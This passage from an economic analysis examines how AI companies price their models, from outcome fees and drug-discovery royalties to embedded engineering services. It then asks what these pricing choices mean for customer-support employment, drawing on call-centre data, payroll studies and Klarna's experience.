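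Breaking even is a low bar, though, because OpenAI could have sold the same tokens for 40 cents whether or not the AI succeeded. To earn as much as it would by selling tokens, it has to charge the list price of an attempt divided by the success rate:

| Success rate | Price that covers serving cost | Price that matches token revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.33 | $1.33 |
| 60% | $0.17 | $0.67 |
| 90% | $0.11 | $0.44 |

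If OpenAI charged everybody 67 cents per completed request, customers with easy requests would keep buying tokens, which cost them only 44 cents per completed request. Customers with hard requests would switch and halve their bills, so the contracts would cover the work OpenAI's models do worst. OpenAI can avoid this by studying each customer's requests before quoting a price, which is probably one reason it has offered the option only to selected large accounts.

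Customers can also raise computing costs through inaccurate prompts, poorly defined business rules and large data requests, according to Verdantix's *OpenAI Trials Outcome-Based Pricing* (2026). A customer paying by the token has a reason to avoid these problems, but under a completion fee OpenAI bears the extra cost. Verdantix also expects these contracts to take longer to agree, because the two sides have to define success together and involve their finance and legal departments. That effort is worthwhile only for customers with a large volume of work, such as millions of support requests.

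A minority of buyers prefer such contracts. In a May survey by the research firm Futurum Group, cited by TNW, 27 percent of buyers preferred to pay for outcomes, while 43 percent preferred to pay for what they consume.

### Bret Taylor's forecast

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told CNBC on 20 July that companies might not have to think about tokens in a year, and that fees would depend on results. Taylor also runs Sierra, which charges for its customer-service agents by results, so he has a financial interest in the forecast coming true.

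According to IT之家's *OpenAI董事会主席布雷特·泰勒大胆预测：一年后企业将不再担心Token成本* (2026), Taylor also argued that other companies would manage tokens on the buyer's behalf, and gave the legal AI company Harvey as an example. This differs from paying for results, because a law firm that pays a fixed fee for an AI tool can ignore tokens but still pays when the tool gets something wrong. Taylor's prediction about token management looks much more likely to come true by his deadline of July 2027 than his prediction about results. If outcome pricing keeps spreading at the pace in the survey that Rike and Buchanan cite, around 30 percent of AI builders will use it by then.

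In a March speech, Taylor gave a better reason for sellers to want outcome pricing. He said the cost of running a leading model had fallen 100-fold in 18 months, which would push the price of a customer-service call towards one cent (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI Chairman Said AI Model Costs Fell 100-Fold in 18 Months*, 2026). A company that sells tokens would lose revenue as costs fell unless customers used many more tokens, while a company that charges a fixed fee per request would keep the saving.

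### A share of discoveries

Friar has suggested charging for results worth far more than a resolved support request. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote in January that licensing, intellectual-property agreements and outcome pricing would "share in the value created" as AI moves into fields such as drug discovery and energy. The Information reported that at Davos the same month, she gave the example of OpenAI taking a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology.

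In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an example of how poorly a token price can reflect the value of a model's output. Advice to restart a computer might be worth a dollar or a few cents, while a suggestion to a drug company about where to move part of a molecule could be worth tens of millions of dollars.

Friar's figures give another reason to want a share. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity, measured by the electricity it uses, rose from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts. Revenue therefore stayed at about $10 billion a year per gigawatt, even though the models improved greatly. If that pattern holds, OpenAI has to add chips to earn more, whereas a royalty on a drug would keep bringing in money without more chips.

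The idea alarmed people who thought OpenAI might claim a share of anything they made with ChatGPT. OpenAI's Kevin Weil replied that any such deal would be a special agreement with a company, would not affect individual users, and was "not something we're doing today", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. In February, chief executive Sam Altman said OpenAI might cover a drug company's AI costs and "get some royalty" in return, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

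Altman's version is a form of investment, with returns that would be slow and uncertain. Suppose a project uses $1 million of tokens at list price and has a 5 percent chance of producing a drug that sells $5 billion over its life. A royalty of 0.4 percent would, on average, bring in as much as selling the tokens. If the money arrived 12 years later and OpenAI wanted a 10 percent annual return, the royalty would have to be about 1.25 percent. Even then, ten such deals would have a 60 percent chance of producing no drug. OpenAI may not want to wait that long. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), it wants staff to focus on short-term revenue before it lists its shares.

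The two sides would also have to agree on how much the model contributed to a discovery. A drug takes years of laboratory work and clinical trials, and the model may have supplied one idea among thousands. Sellers of sales software already have this problem. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* quotes a warning from Stripe that a rise in sales could come from "product tweaks, marketing campaigns or seasonality". A contract can avoid the argument by giving OpenAI a royalty on any drug from a named project, whatever the model contributed. But the drug company would then have a reason to offer its least promising projects.

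OpenAI would need a contract to own any part of a discovery made with its model, because a US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. Drug companies would be reluctant to sign one, since anyone who later wanted to license the drug or buy the company would have to take OpenAI's rights into account.

Enforcing the contract would be harder still. A chemist could get an idea from GPT-6.2 Astra, develop it with Claude and finish the work on an open model inside the company, and OpenAI's records would show only the first step. OpenAI would have to inspect confidential research to trace the rest, and few drug companies would allow that from a supplier that also works with their competitors. These problems are smallest when OpenAI commits its own money and staff to a project from the start.

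Constellation Research's *OpenAI's 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise* comments that pricing based on value usually appeals more to sellers than to customers. A large drug company can buy tokens from Anthropic or Google and keep all the revenue from its drug. Altman's royalty offer would most help a small drug company that is short of cash.

### Engineers inside the client

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a services business that sends engineers to work inside client companies. The details come from Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) and from the launch announcement by OpenAI (2026):

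| | OpenAI Deployment Company | Anthropic's services firm |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 11 May | 4 May |
| Owners and backers | OpenAI has a majority and control; 19 partners, led by the investment firm TPG | Founded by Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs; backers include Apollo, GIC and Sequoia |
| Initial money | more than $4 billion | not stated |
| Engineers | about 150 from Tomoro, a consultancy it agreed to buy | its own, working with Anthropic's staff; number not stated |
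| Clients | organisations with complex operations | mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems |

Chowdhry's *Anthropic Partners With Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, And Goldman* (2026) puts Anthropic's venture at $1.5 billion, a figure that isn't in Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's deployment arm has grown since its launch, and in July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would bring it to hundreds of engineers, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

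Both businesses work in much the same way. A small team looks for the tasks where AI would help most, then builds a system and connects it to the client's data and tools. Anthropic's example is a network of doctors' practices, where clinicians spend hours a day on notes, billing codes and insurance approvals. Engineers would build tools to shorten that work, and the clinicians would go on treating patients. The services firm therefore sells the work of fitting AI into a business, which token buyers would otherwise have to do themselves. Neither announcement gives prices or covers who is liable if a system fails.

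This work doesn't scale the way a model does. If four engineers spent six months with each client, a staff of 150 could serve about 75 clients a year. OpenAI's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and the original staff of 150 would need about 27 years to serve that many. By comparison, more than a million businesses have adopted OpenAI's products and APIs.

Those partners are useful because they bring customers. An investment firm that owns a manufacturer can encourage it to hire the Deployment Company, and profits from both companies if the project works. The firm also has a motive to recommend the Deployment Company when another supplier would be better, so the manufacturer's other shareholders should want to see competing quotes. Goldman Sachs has hedged by backing both ventures.

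Services could also make pay-on-completion contracts less risky for OpenAI. If its own engineers have built the system and cleaned up the client's instructions, OpenAI can estimate much better how often the AI will succeed and what each attempt will cost. OpenAI has not publicly linked its services to these contracts.

### Why not do the work and keep the profit?

In *OpenAI CFO：当AI让一切“经验”贬值，什么才是企业的稀缺品？*, 赵 reports an example Friar gave in September of why businesses are willing to pay for AI. An engineer costs $250,000 a year, and a $12,000 tool lets that engineer produce as much as three. Two more engineers would have cost $500,000, so the seller receives 2.4 percent of what the buyer gains. If a model is that useful, OpenAI could in principle stop selling access to it, start a software company and keep far more of that gain.

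Selling the work itself is harder than it looks because most of the price can go to costs other than tokens. Suppose an accountant charges $400 for a tax return and uses $5 of tokens to prepare it. Finding the client, collecting the records, checking and signing the return, and paying for insurance cost another $350, which leaves a profit of $45. The model company spends $1.25 to serve the tokens and makes a profit of $3.75.

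If the model company prepared the return itself, with the same other costs as the accountant, it would make $48.75, thirteen times as much. But if those other costs were 14 percent higher, it would make nothing. Most of the $400 pays for things the model doesn't do, and the accountant has had years to learn to do them cheaply.

### What customers have and model companies lack

Much of what the $350 pays for is hard to buy. A hospital has its patients' records and licensed doctors, and its patients trust it or at least know where to complain. When a model company sells tokens, the customer decides whether an answer is good enough to use and usually takes the blame if it isn't. A model company that treated patients or filed tax returns would take on that liability for thousands of clients at once.

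Amodei gave a version of this argument to Patel. He said Anthropic could sell a coding tool because its own staff wrote code all day and quickly found out what worked. It had none of the resources needed to start a pharmaceutical company, he said, even though he has a background in biology.

A model company could overcome some of this by buying an accountancy firm, along with its clients, licences and experienced staff. The Deployment Company has $4 billion to spend partly on acquisitions, though the two it has announced are both firms that put AI into other businesses. Insurers might also start to cover work done by AI at a reasonable price. The advantage would shrink further if models learned to do more of the $350 of other work, such as dealing with clients, but accountants could rent those models too.

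### Rivals with similar models

If OpenAI kept its best model for its own accountancy firm, other accountants would rent Claude or Gemini. OpenAI would lose their token fees and compete with firms that had almost the same technology and more clients. Competition would push the price of a tax return towards the cost of preparing it, and most of the gain would go to the people filing returns.

This would change if OpenAI had a model that no one else could match for several years. It might then do the work much more cheaply than other firms and have time to build the rest of the business. A lead of a few months would be too short, because people don't change accountants that quickly.

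Amodei told Patel that AI would probably have three or four main suppliers, like cloud computing, because entry is so expensive, and that their profits would be moderate. He also thinks models differ more than cloud services do. Patel had pointed out that a company's margin depends on how good the alternative is, so a model company has to keep improving to keep its prices up.

### Thousands of uses at once

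A company that sells access to its model doesn't have to know what the model is best for. Amodei described a thousand people trying different things with each new model, with a hundred of those attempts becoming start-ups, ten becoming large successes, and two or three becoming the main ways people use that generation of models. He expects the API to last because each new model makes new uses possible, while any particular product can become outdated.

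The customers also pay for the failures. If each of those thousand attempts costs $200,000 in salaries, the customers together spend $200 million finding out what works, and the model company collects token fees from each. To run the same experiments itself, the company would have to spend the $200 million and manage a thousand projects in industries it doesn't know.

Capable agents could weaken this argument by making experiments much cheaper. If an agent could design a product, build it and find its first customers for $2,000, a model company could try a thousand ideas for $2 million. It would still need real customers to learn which ones worked, and customers could use the same agents to run their own experiments.

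### Customers who become competitors

A model company that enters its customers' business risks losing those customers. Suppose accountants prepare 10 million tax returns a year with its model, which earns it $37.5 million. If it opened its own accounting firm and all of them left, it would have to prepare about 770,000 returns itself to make up the loss, or 8 percent of the market. That might be achievable, but lawyers and architects would notice what had happened to the accountants, and some of them would leave before the company entered their industries.

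Customers' threat to leave is weaker when they have no better supplier. Cursor kept buying Claude while Claude Code took business from it, because programmers wanted Claude. If every model company competed with its customers, switching between them would achieve little, and open models would be the main alternative.

The services businesses test how much conflict customers will accept. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Anthropic's firm as a direct competitor to the largest consultancies, several of which also help Anthropic sell Claude. Anthropic has tried to limit the conflict by leaving the largest companies to partners such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC and aiming its own firm at mid-sized ones. OpenAI instead made consultancies such as McKinsey and Capgemini investors in its business, so they gain when it wins work they might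 have done.

### Would better models change the answer?

Some people expect AI companies to stop renting out their best models once those models can do highly valuable work without help. The strongest argument for this is that chips are scarce. If an hour of chip time can either answer a customer's questions for $100 or design something worth $1,000, a company that can do both would earn less by renting out its models.

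Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic's staff used Claude Code to speed up their own research before the company sold it. OpenAI used its own models to help develop a chip called Jalapeno, and had the final design ready for manufacture within nine months. It has also started to charge for results and to work inside client organisations, which brings it closer to doing the work itself. Amodei told Patel that he expected some AI companies to charge for results, or by the hour as people do.

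In chip design, however, OpenAI used AI on its own chip and then began selling AI to other chip designers, rather than setting up a business to design chips for them. Anthropic released Claude Code to the public after seeing how popular it was with its own staff. In both cases, the company first used the model internally, then decided it could earn more by also letting others use it.

Friar also said that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, a low-cost model, by 80 percent, which helped to increase its use roughly tenfold. Revenue from the model would therefore have roughly doubled. Profit may not have, since serving ten times as many tokens costs more, but the higher price had clearly shut out a lot of demand.

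A model company would gain most from keeping its model for work that needs no client, licence or private data, such as trading on financial markets. That work would have to earn more than the chips would bring in from customers. OpenAI brings in roughly $10 billion a year for each gigawatt, and the figure for chips that serve customers is higher, because the gigawatts counted include chips used for training. If OpenAI moved a tenth of a gigawatt from customers to trading, it would have to earn at least $1 billion a year to come out ahead, which a very successful trading firm can do. With a full gigawatt it would have to earn more than $10 billion, which few such firms have ever managed, and it would make less on each trade as it traded more. A model company could therefore keep some of its chips for a few very profitable uses of its own and still earn most of its money by renting out the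 rest.

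## Customer-support jobs: what the way AI is sold means for workers

A seller that charges for finished work is paid for the same thing as an employee, so this kind of contract might be expected to eliminate more jobs than selling tokens. Customer support is a good test of this idea because companies buy AI for it by the token, by the seat, by the conversation and by the resolved request.

### One support desk under different contracts

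Suppose a company gets 100,000 support requests a month and its staff handle them for $6 each, or $600,000 in all. The company then has an AI agent try every request first. The agent resolves 60 percent and passes the other 40,000 to staff, who handle them for $240,000.

If the company builds the agent itself and each attempt uses 40 cents of tokens, the AI costs $40,000 a month and the desk costs $280,000. If it pays 99 cents for each resolved request, Fin's price for chat and email, the AI costs $59,400 and the desk costs $299,400. The table also includes $2 per conversation, Salesforce's launch price for Agentforce, and a worse agent that resolves only 30 percent:

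| | 60% resolved | 30% resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Tokens, $0.40 per attempt | $280,000 | $460,000 |
| Outcome fee, $0.99 per resolution | $299,400 | $449,700 |
| Fee of $2 per conversation | $440,000 | $620,000 |
| Requests left for staff | 40,000 | 70,000 |

The number of requests left for staff depends on how good the agent is, not on the contract, which shifts risk and profit between buyer and seller. If the seller of resolutions spends 40 cents on each attempt, it makes $19,400 a month at the higher resolution rate, the same amount the buyer would have saved by paying for tokens. At the lower rate, the seller loses $10,300 and the buyer spends that much less than it would have on tokens.

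The token figures leave out the cost of building the agent and checking its answers. If the supporting systems make up half the agent's cost, the middle of the FinOps Foundation's range, they add $40,000 to the $40,000 token bill. The desk then costs $320,000 a month at the 60 percent rate, more than with the outcome fee. A buyer of resolutions should check the answers too, but it doesn't have to build the agent.

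### How a contract could still affect staff

The contract can affect staff indirectly by influencing whether the buyer uses an agent. Under the outcome fee, the desk saves $5.01 on every resolved request, so it is unlikely to lose money by trying one. Paying for tokens saves money once the agent resolves about 7 percent of requests, while paying $2 per conversation does so only once it resolves a third. A cautious buyer who can't predict the rate may therefore accept an outcome fee and refuse a fee per conversation.

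These thresholds depend on wages. If staff in a lower-wage country handled each request for $1.50, AI billed by the token would have to resolve 27 percent of requests to break even, and a fee of $2 per conversation could never pay for itself. The outcome fee would save only 51 cents per resolved request, which might not justify the trouble of switching.

The contract could also affect how quickly the agent improves. If the resolution rate rises from 60 to 70 percent, staff handle 30,000 requests, a quarter fewer than before. Intercom earns 99 cents for each extra resolution and has worked hard to get them. A support desk that pays for tokens saves the whole $6, so it has an even stronger motive, but it can learn only from its own requests, while Intercom can learn from those of thousands of buyers.

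A company that sells seats has the opposite interest. Suppose the desk employs 100 people and pays $125 a month per person for an AI tool. If the tool makes 60 of them unnecessary, the seller's revenue falls from $12,500 to $5,000 a month. The seller would rather offer a tool that helps staff work, though such a tool can reduce jobs too. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) cites a study published in 2025 in which AI assistance raised the number of issues that support workers resolved per hour by 15 percent. With that gain, the desk would need 87 people instead of 100 to handle the same number of requests.

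### Call-centre employment

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that customer support would be "totally gone". Sellers (2026) contrasts this forecast with continued growth in the Philippines in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. Support jobs worldwide have fallen, but slowly. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put global call-centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak.

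Revelio, a workforce data company, builds its headcounts from public records such as online professional profiles, which may track low-paid workers less well than payrolls do. Headcount fell from a year earlier in only the latest eight of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the steepest fall was in the most recent quarter. The decline began in high-income countries around the time AI chatbots spread.

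The timing alone doesn't prove much, but Revelio also compared call centres with other office work. In middle-income countries, employment in both grew together until ChatGPT's launch. Since then, call-centre employment has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing. A general slump in office hiring therefore can't explain the gap, but other changes specific to call centres might, such as companies moving simple requests to apps and websites.

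The 5 percent fall in employment is also small compared with the improvement in AI agents. Fin's average resolution rate roughly doubled between its launch in 2023 and the autumn of 2026. If most support desks had used agents that good and the number of requests had stayed the same, employment would have fallen far more. Either most desks still use AI for a small part of their work, or they now answer many more requests.

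Few call-centre workers who change jobs move into better-paid office work. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of those in middle-income countries went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

### Growth in the Philippines and South Africa

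The Philippines is one of the world's main suppliers of outsourced support, and its industry grew in 2025. Its trade association counted 1.68 million full-time employees, up about 4 percent, or roughly 60,000 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). South Africa's industry is also growing, and its industry body counted 26,346 new jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year (Mzekandaba, 2026, *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*).

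Both counts come from associations that want to attract clients and government support. The Philippine total also includes back-office work, so it doesn't show how many people answer calls. Jobs could be growing in these two countries while falling globally if companies are moving support away from richer countries, where the decline in Revelio's data began. Revelio's finding that call centres have stalled or shrunk in middle-income countries fits the Philippine figures less well. The back-office jobs may explain some of the difference, and timing may explain some too, since the Philippine count stops at 2025.

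AI can itself encourage companies to move support work abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when software removes language barriers. The same article describes research on an early AI feature that translated eBay listings and raised international exports by 17.5 percent. A post on the blog of the vendor eSkill, *AI is overtaking contact centers. What’s left for human agents?*, quotes the co-founder of Sanas, a start-up whose software changes the accents of offshore workers. He says the software has helped create thousands of jobs in India. He has a commercial interest in that claim, though, and the new jobs may replace old ones in Ohio.

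The Philippine industry is less healthy than its headcount suggests. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows. The industry has cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best. The economist J.C. Punongbayan writes in The Straits Times that the cut looks partly like a correction of an over-ambitious target, which would have required about 9.6 percent annual growth. He adds that hiring might have been stronger without AI, and that US proposals to discourage offshoring could make clients postpone expansion. These effects can't be separated using an industry total.

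### Payroll records and young workers

Payroll records can show which workers are affected. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and sorted occupations by how much of their work a language model could do.

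The study found no broad loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

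Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, found the same pattern in payroll data for customer service representatives, where the number of young workers had dropped while employment among older ones was stable or growing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP sample, which has relatively more big firms, than in national surveys. But the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs, which supports AI as a cause.

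A study of unemployment had more reassuring results. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the US government's monthly household survey for the summer of 2026 to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. It found no significant relative rise in recent graduates' unemployment, even after counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

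Both studies can be right. A graduate who would once have started in customer support and now works in a shop counts as employed in the survey, but is missing from the customer-support jobs in the payroll data. Graduate unemployment is also a weak measure of how support workers are doing, because many of them have no degree.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but reduced hiring. These companies are Anthropic's customers, so they may be unusually keen on AI, and managers may not want to talk about layoffs. Even so, their accounts agree with the payroll data that the people who lose out are often those who would otherwise have been hired, a group that counts of dismissals leave out.

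### Klarna's cut and its rehiring

The Swedish lender Klarna is the best-known company to have replaced support workers with AI and later changed its mind. In 2024, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that its AI assistant did the work of 700 employees. Finextra reports that Klarna had shrunk its own staff from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year by not replacing people who left, and that Siemiatkowski hoped to reach 2,000.

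Klarna's assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two-thirds of the company's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Divided among 700 people, that comes to about 156 conversations each per working day, or roughly three minutes per conversation. Most of the conversations must have been simple, unless Klarna's staff usually chatted with several customers at once.

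In May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, which led to "lower quality". The company began hiring support agents who could log in and work remotely when needed. Outsource Accelerator reported that the AI assistant was still handling around two-thirds of enquiries, although headlines described the change as a retreat from AI. Klarna told Fortune (2025) that, apart from the freelance support agents, it was still not replacing employees who left.

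The new agents didn't necessarily add jobs either. Siemiatkowski hoped they would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through outsourcing companies, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Because Klarna outsourced so much of its support, the assistant probably removed more work from those companies than from Klarna's own payroll. The fall from 5,000 to 3,800 is therefore a poor measure of the assistant's effect on support workers.

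Sacra reports that, by Klarna's own estimate, the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents by early 2026, about a fifth more than before the rehiring. Klarna was keeping people mainly for its most valued customers, while the AI answered easy questions.

Klarna built an assistant on a model company's technology. As far as is publicly known, it didn't hire an "AI employee" or pay a fee per resolved request, yet it still cut the number of people it needed. It would have had much the same reason to do so if it had paid for each resolution.

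### Who hands over whole tasks

Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude in its Anthropic Economic Index series. It counts a conversation as automated when the user has Claude complete a task with little input, and as augmented when the two work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77 percent of business use through the API was automated, compared with about 50 percent of use on its chat website. This difference does not by itself show that selling by the token leads to automation or that selling subscriptions leads to collaboration.

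Later editions make the difference less certain. PPC Land reported that 53 percent of chat conversations were augmented in February 2026, so a little under half were automated. For the same month, Anthropic (2026) found that automation had dropped sharply in the API data, although API users were still far more likely than chat users to give Claude an instruction and leave it to work. Part of the drop may come from how Anthropic counts tasks, because Claude Code made up a large share of the API sample and splits one job into many small calls that Anthropic labels as separate tasks.

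Users also choose between chat and the API to suit the job. Anyone can type a question into a chat window, but using the API means writing a program, which few people would do for a problem they want to talk through. A company that wants to answer billing questions automatically needs the API whatever the price. Anthropic found that automated support for payments and billing was common in its API data.

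The latest edition, from June 2026, contains a better test of whether price matters, though it doesn't update the comparison between the API and chat. Anthropic (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate how much Claude decided for itself in Claude Code and in the company's chat and office products. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and the average difference was 0.37 points. About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more of the same task. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat and a single instruction in Claude Code.

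Many people use chat and Claude Code on one subscription with a shared limit, so they pay the same way for both but delegate different amounts in each. Better models in Claude Code don't fully explain the difference, because a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only Sonnet sessions. The users may still differ, since Claude Code attracts programmers, and some of them pay by the token.

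The payroll study gives another reason to separate how AI is used from how it is sold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the Economic Index to identify occupations where Claude mostly automates tasks, and found that the decline in young workers' employment was concentrated there. Where people mostly used Claude to support their own work, employment was flat or rising. The study's main results rely on the index's March 2025 edition, which covered only the consumer app. So the link between automation and fewer young workers appears even in data from a product that people use for free or for a flat fee.

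Delegating a task to AI is also different from losing it to AI. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. A manager who sets up an AI support agent could easily share that optimism, but the staff who used to handle the agent's requests probably aren't in the sample.

### The argument that selling work replaces people

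An AI company that charges for work can target its customers' wage budgets instead of their smaller software budgets, as Cognition does with Devin. One that charges per resolved request earns nothing when a person handles the request, so its profit grows as staff handle a smaller share of the work. Revelio Labs notes that TP, a global call-centre operator, wants to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and that the chief executive of its competitor TaskUs has said AI agents could lower support costs by 25 to 50 percent.

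The weak point in this argument is that a buyer of tokens wants the same savings. In the support desk example, replacing a person on one more request saves $6 under token pricing and $5.01 under the outcome fee, so the buyer has slightly less reason to cut staff when it pays for results.

The argument that the way AI is sold affects jobs is stronger when it is about budgets. If a manager pays for an AI agent from the wage budget, the savings have to come from wages too, so the support desk will probably stop replacing people who leave. A manager who buys the same agent with the software budget may keep everybody and answer customers faster. The unit of sale would then matter by influencing the office politics over which budget to use, though a buyer could also pay for tokens from the wage budget.

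### The argument that cheaper service creates work

In the example, the token route cuts the average cost of a request from $6 to $2.80. At that price, a company might offer support around the clock, in more languages, or to customers who previously got none. Intercom's chief executive says many companies use Fin to serve customers who previously got no support. According to Fortune, Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is fuelling the expansion of the whole industry.

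But requests would have to increase a great deal to keep all the staff busy. If AI resolves 60 percent of them, the desk needs 250,000 requests a month, two and a half times as many as before, to leave staff with the original 100,000. Cheaper support doesn't usually cause people to have more trouble with their orders, so most of the growth would have to come from customers who previously had no support.

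Staff also keep the harder cases, which take longer. Suppose the 60,000 requests that AI resolves used to cost $4 each and the remaining 40,000 cost $9, which still averages $6. The remaining work costs $360,000, so the staff's workload falls by 40 percent instead of 60. Volume would have to rise by only two-thirds to keep everyone employed. The company also saves less than it expected, because the AI handles the cheaper requests.

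Some evidence suggests that support jobs are changing in this way. eSkill cites a Gartner survey in which 85 percent of support leaders were expanding the duties of human agents as AI reduced the number of contacts. The survey doesn't show whether they were also cutting the number of agents. The Cornell sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky expects AI's weaknesses to keep call centres in business, according to Fortune. His argument holds only as long as those weaknesses last, and AI agents now resolve many requests that they couldn't resolve in 2023.

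Harder cases also suit experienced staff better than beginners. In the study of AI assistance cited by The Straits Times, less experienced workers gained the most, because the software helped them answer customers. An agent that answers simple questions by itself takes away the work beginners used to learn from. The same model can therefore help new staff or make them unnecessary, depending on whether the product assists them or answers customers itself.

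### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence would come from individual support desks, where the amount of human work is:

staff hours = requests × (1 − share resolved by AI) × hours per remaining request

Cheaper service keeps staff hours from falling only if growth in the number of requests, and in the time spent on each one left to staff, offsets the share that AI resolves. Suppose a desk's requests grow by 20 percent, AI resolves 60 percent of them, and the rest take 50 percent longer than the old average. Staff hours are then 1.2 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.72 of what they were. The extra requests and harder cases make up for more than half of the hours lost to AI, but the desk still needs 28 percent fewer hours than before.

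The count of support workers has to include outsourced staff, because a company like Klarna could halve its support workforce without changing its own payroll. It also has to run for at least a year, because support desks shrink mainly by not replacing people who leave. If 30 of a desk's 100 workers leave each year, it can shrink to 70 in twelve months without dismissing anyone. Recording the ages of new staff would show whether the cuts fall mostly on beginners.

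It is harder to test whether the unit of sale affects jobs, because a company that has already decided to cut staff may prefer to pay by result. In the cleanest test, a seller would offer similar companies the same agent, randomly assign them to a usage price or an outcome fee, and set the prices so that the expected bills were equal. HubSpot's switch from a fee per conversation to a fee per resolution came close, but it also cut most bills by more than half, so any fall in its customers' support staff could be due to the lower price. If bills and resolution rates were the same in both groups and staff hours still fell further under the outcome fee, the contract itself would be causing job losses.
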